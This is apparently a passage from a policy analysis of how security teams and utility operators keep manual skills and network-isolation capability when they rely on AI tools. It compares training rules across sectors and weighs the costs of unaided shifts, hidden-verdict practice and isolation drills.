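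The intruder-detecting AI in the Commission's example only raises alerts and runs separately from the systems that control the grid, but some cases are less clear. A defence tool that can disconnect a pump controller by itself could affect the water supply directly, though its maker might describe it as purely a cybersecurity product. That description matters because the amendment on EUR-Lex bases a system's safety function on the purpose its provider intends. The rules for products may also differ. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes a Commission position, apparently from before the amendment, that AI security components in internet-connected devices could be high-risk.

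| Rule or guidance | Binding? | Practice specified |
|---|---|---|
| US reactor operators | Yes | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter, a yearly test and practice with abnormal events |
| US airline pilots | Yes | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days, with no minimum time flying by hand |
| North American grid | Yes | Yearly restoration training, two regional drills a year, and a cyber response test every 15 months |
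| EU financial firms | Yes, if selected | A simulated attack every three years, with the AI left on |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | None |
| Joint guidance on AI in OT | No | Training and fallback plans, but no hours or drills |
| CI Fortify | No | Regular isolation tests and practice in changing to manual work, with no set frequency |

### What practice costs and when isolation is the better purchase

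Regular unaided work reduces analysts' output much more than testing does. At the speeds in the university SOC's small trial, an analyst handles 30 tickets in an eight-hour shift without the AI and 48 with it. Working one shift in ten without the AI would reduce the analyst's output by just under 4%. A stronger AI would increase this loss, but never beyond 10%, because the analyst would still have the AI for the other nine shifts.

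Nobody knows whether one shift in ten is enough to maintain manual skill. In the model by Singh, Ghosh and Dai, using its illustrative values, a worker would have to do more than half the work to keep their skill constant, whereas reactor operators can keep their licence with about a ninth of their shifts. A SOC could find its own answer by repeatedly testing its staff with planted attacks, though a small team might need several years of results.

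Analysts can practise on real alerts without leaving the organisation less protected. The AI can investigate every alert as usual and hide its verdict until the analyst has decided. If the analyst misses an attack, the AI may still catch it, and the SOC can compare the two decisions. Hiding the verdict also avoids the problem Siddique described, in which people who start by reading the AI's analysis think within its categories. Comparing decisions is less reliable than testing analysts with planted cases, because nobody knows the right answer to every real alert. Analysts may also try less hard if they know the AI will check them.

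Live isolation drills carry more risk. Cutting the water company's links could stop a pump or prevent an alarm from reaching anyone. The company can limit the danger by drilling during the day, when demand is low, with engineers ready to reconnect everything. That is a sensible way to start, but it doesn't show whether two tired people could do the same at night. It is much better for a hidden dependency to stop a pump during a drill than during an attack, when reconnecting might let the intruder back in.

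A company with little money may get more from isolation, which needs little diagnosis, than from training extra investigators. Separate network equipment also needs no practice. But Heidi Hutchison, a senior official at the Australian Signals Directorate, told iTnews that operators would need to invest and might have to change how their systems are built. They also have to keep their maps of connections current.

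Isolation also moves much of the work to the plant's operators. If the water company had to keep three extra posts staffed around the clock, it would need to fill 63 eight-hour shifts a week, or about 819 over three months. Thirteen full-time people could just cover them if nobody was ill or on holiday. The company would need far fewer people if the controllers kept running and staff only had to visit each site a few times a day. A weekend-long isolation drill would give a fair idea of how many people are needed, which an hour-long drill cannot do.

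An intruder already inside the OT can still cause harm after the links are cut, and somebody has to decide when it is safe to reconnect. The water company therefore still needs access to a few good investigators, but isolation gives them time to arrive. It could reasonably pay for separation and operator drills first, and rely partly on an outside firm for the investigation. A bank that serves customers online gains less from isolation, since disconnecting would stop much of its business. It would need to spend more of the same budget on investigators who can work without the AI and engineers who can rebuild its systems quickly.
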